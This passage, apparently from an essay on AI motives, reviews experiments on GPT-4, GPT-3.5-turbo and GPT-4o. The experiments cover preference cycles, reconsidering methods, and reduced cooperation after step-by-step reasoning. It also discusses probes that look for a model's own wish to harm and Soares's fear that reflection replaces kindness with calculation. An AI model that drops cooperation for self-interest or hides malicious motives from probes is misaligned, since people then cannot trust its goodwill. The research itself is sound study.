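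These judgments were about somebody else. If models describe themselves in the same way, their claims of goodwill deserve somewhat less trust, while a model that reports little malice may be right. Developers could use similar probes to look for a model's own wish to harm, but they would have to show that the probe detected the wish itself, since a model can understand revenge in a story without wanting it.

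### What happens when models think again

In 2024, Lucassen and colleagues tested whether more capable models were more likely to reconsider what they were doing. They had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 begin solving equations by a method that wouldn't work, and interrupted at intervals to ask whether the models should try another approach. GPT-4 became more likely to recommend a change shortly before it switched methods, but GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern.

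In another experiment, the models chose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion. A model might prefer card A to B, B to C and C to A. Such a cycle is a weakness because someone could charge the model a little for each swap until it was back to the card it started with. GPT-4 had fewer of these cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers showed GPT-4 a cycle and asked whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove it, GPT-4 always chose to, under all six wordings of the question. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept the cycle.

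Lucassen and colleagues concluded that preference instability increases with capability, but their results are more mixed. Although GPT-4's preferences were more consistent to begin with, it was also less likely to accept inconsistencies once it detected them. If this holds for social motives, a more capable model should be more likely to resolve a conflict like being angry every Monday and sorry every Tuesday.

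GPT-4 was correcting its choice of means, not a final goal, because a player wants good cards in order to win. So the correction doesn't show that the model would settle the conflict by giving up its anger.

Li and Shirado found that GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials of a one-off public goods game when it answered straight away, but in only 33% when it first worked through 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reconsider its first decision also made it much less likely to contribute. This slightly resembles the outcome Soares feared, in which an AI replaces its kindness with calculation. Since o1 also punished less than GPT-4o, deliberation may weaken both kindness and retaliation.

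The way the model deliberated may have made this result more likely. GPT-4o had written its own list of reasoning steps, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. It might have contributed more often if the last step had been to consider what was fair, or been more willing to punish if that step had been to consider what a cheat deserved.
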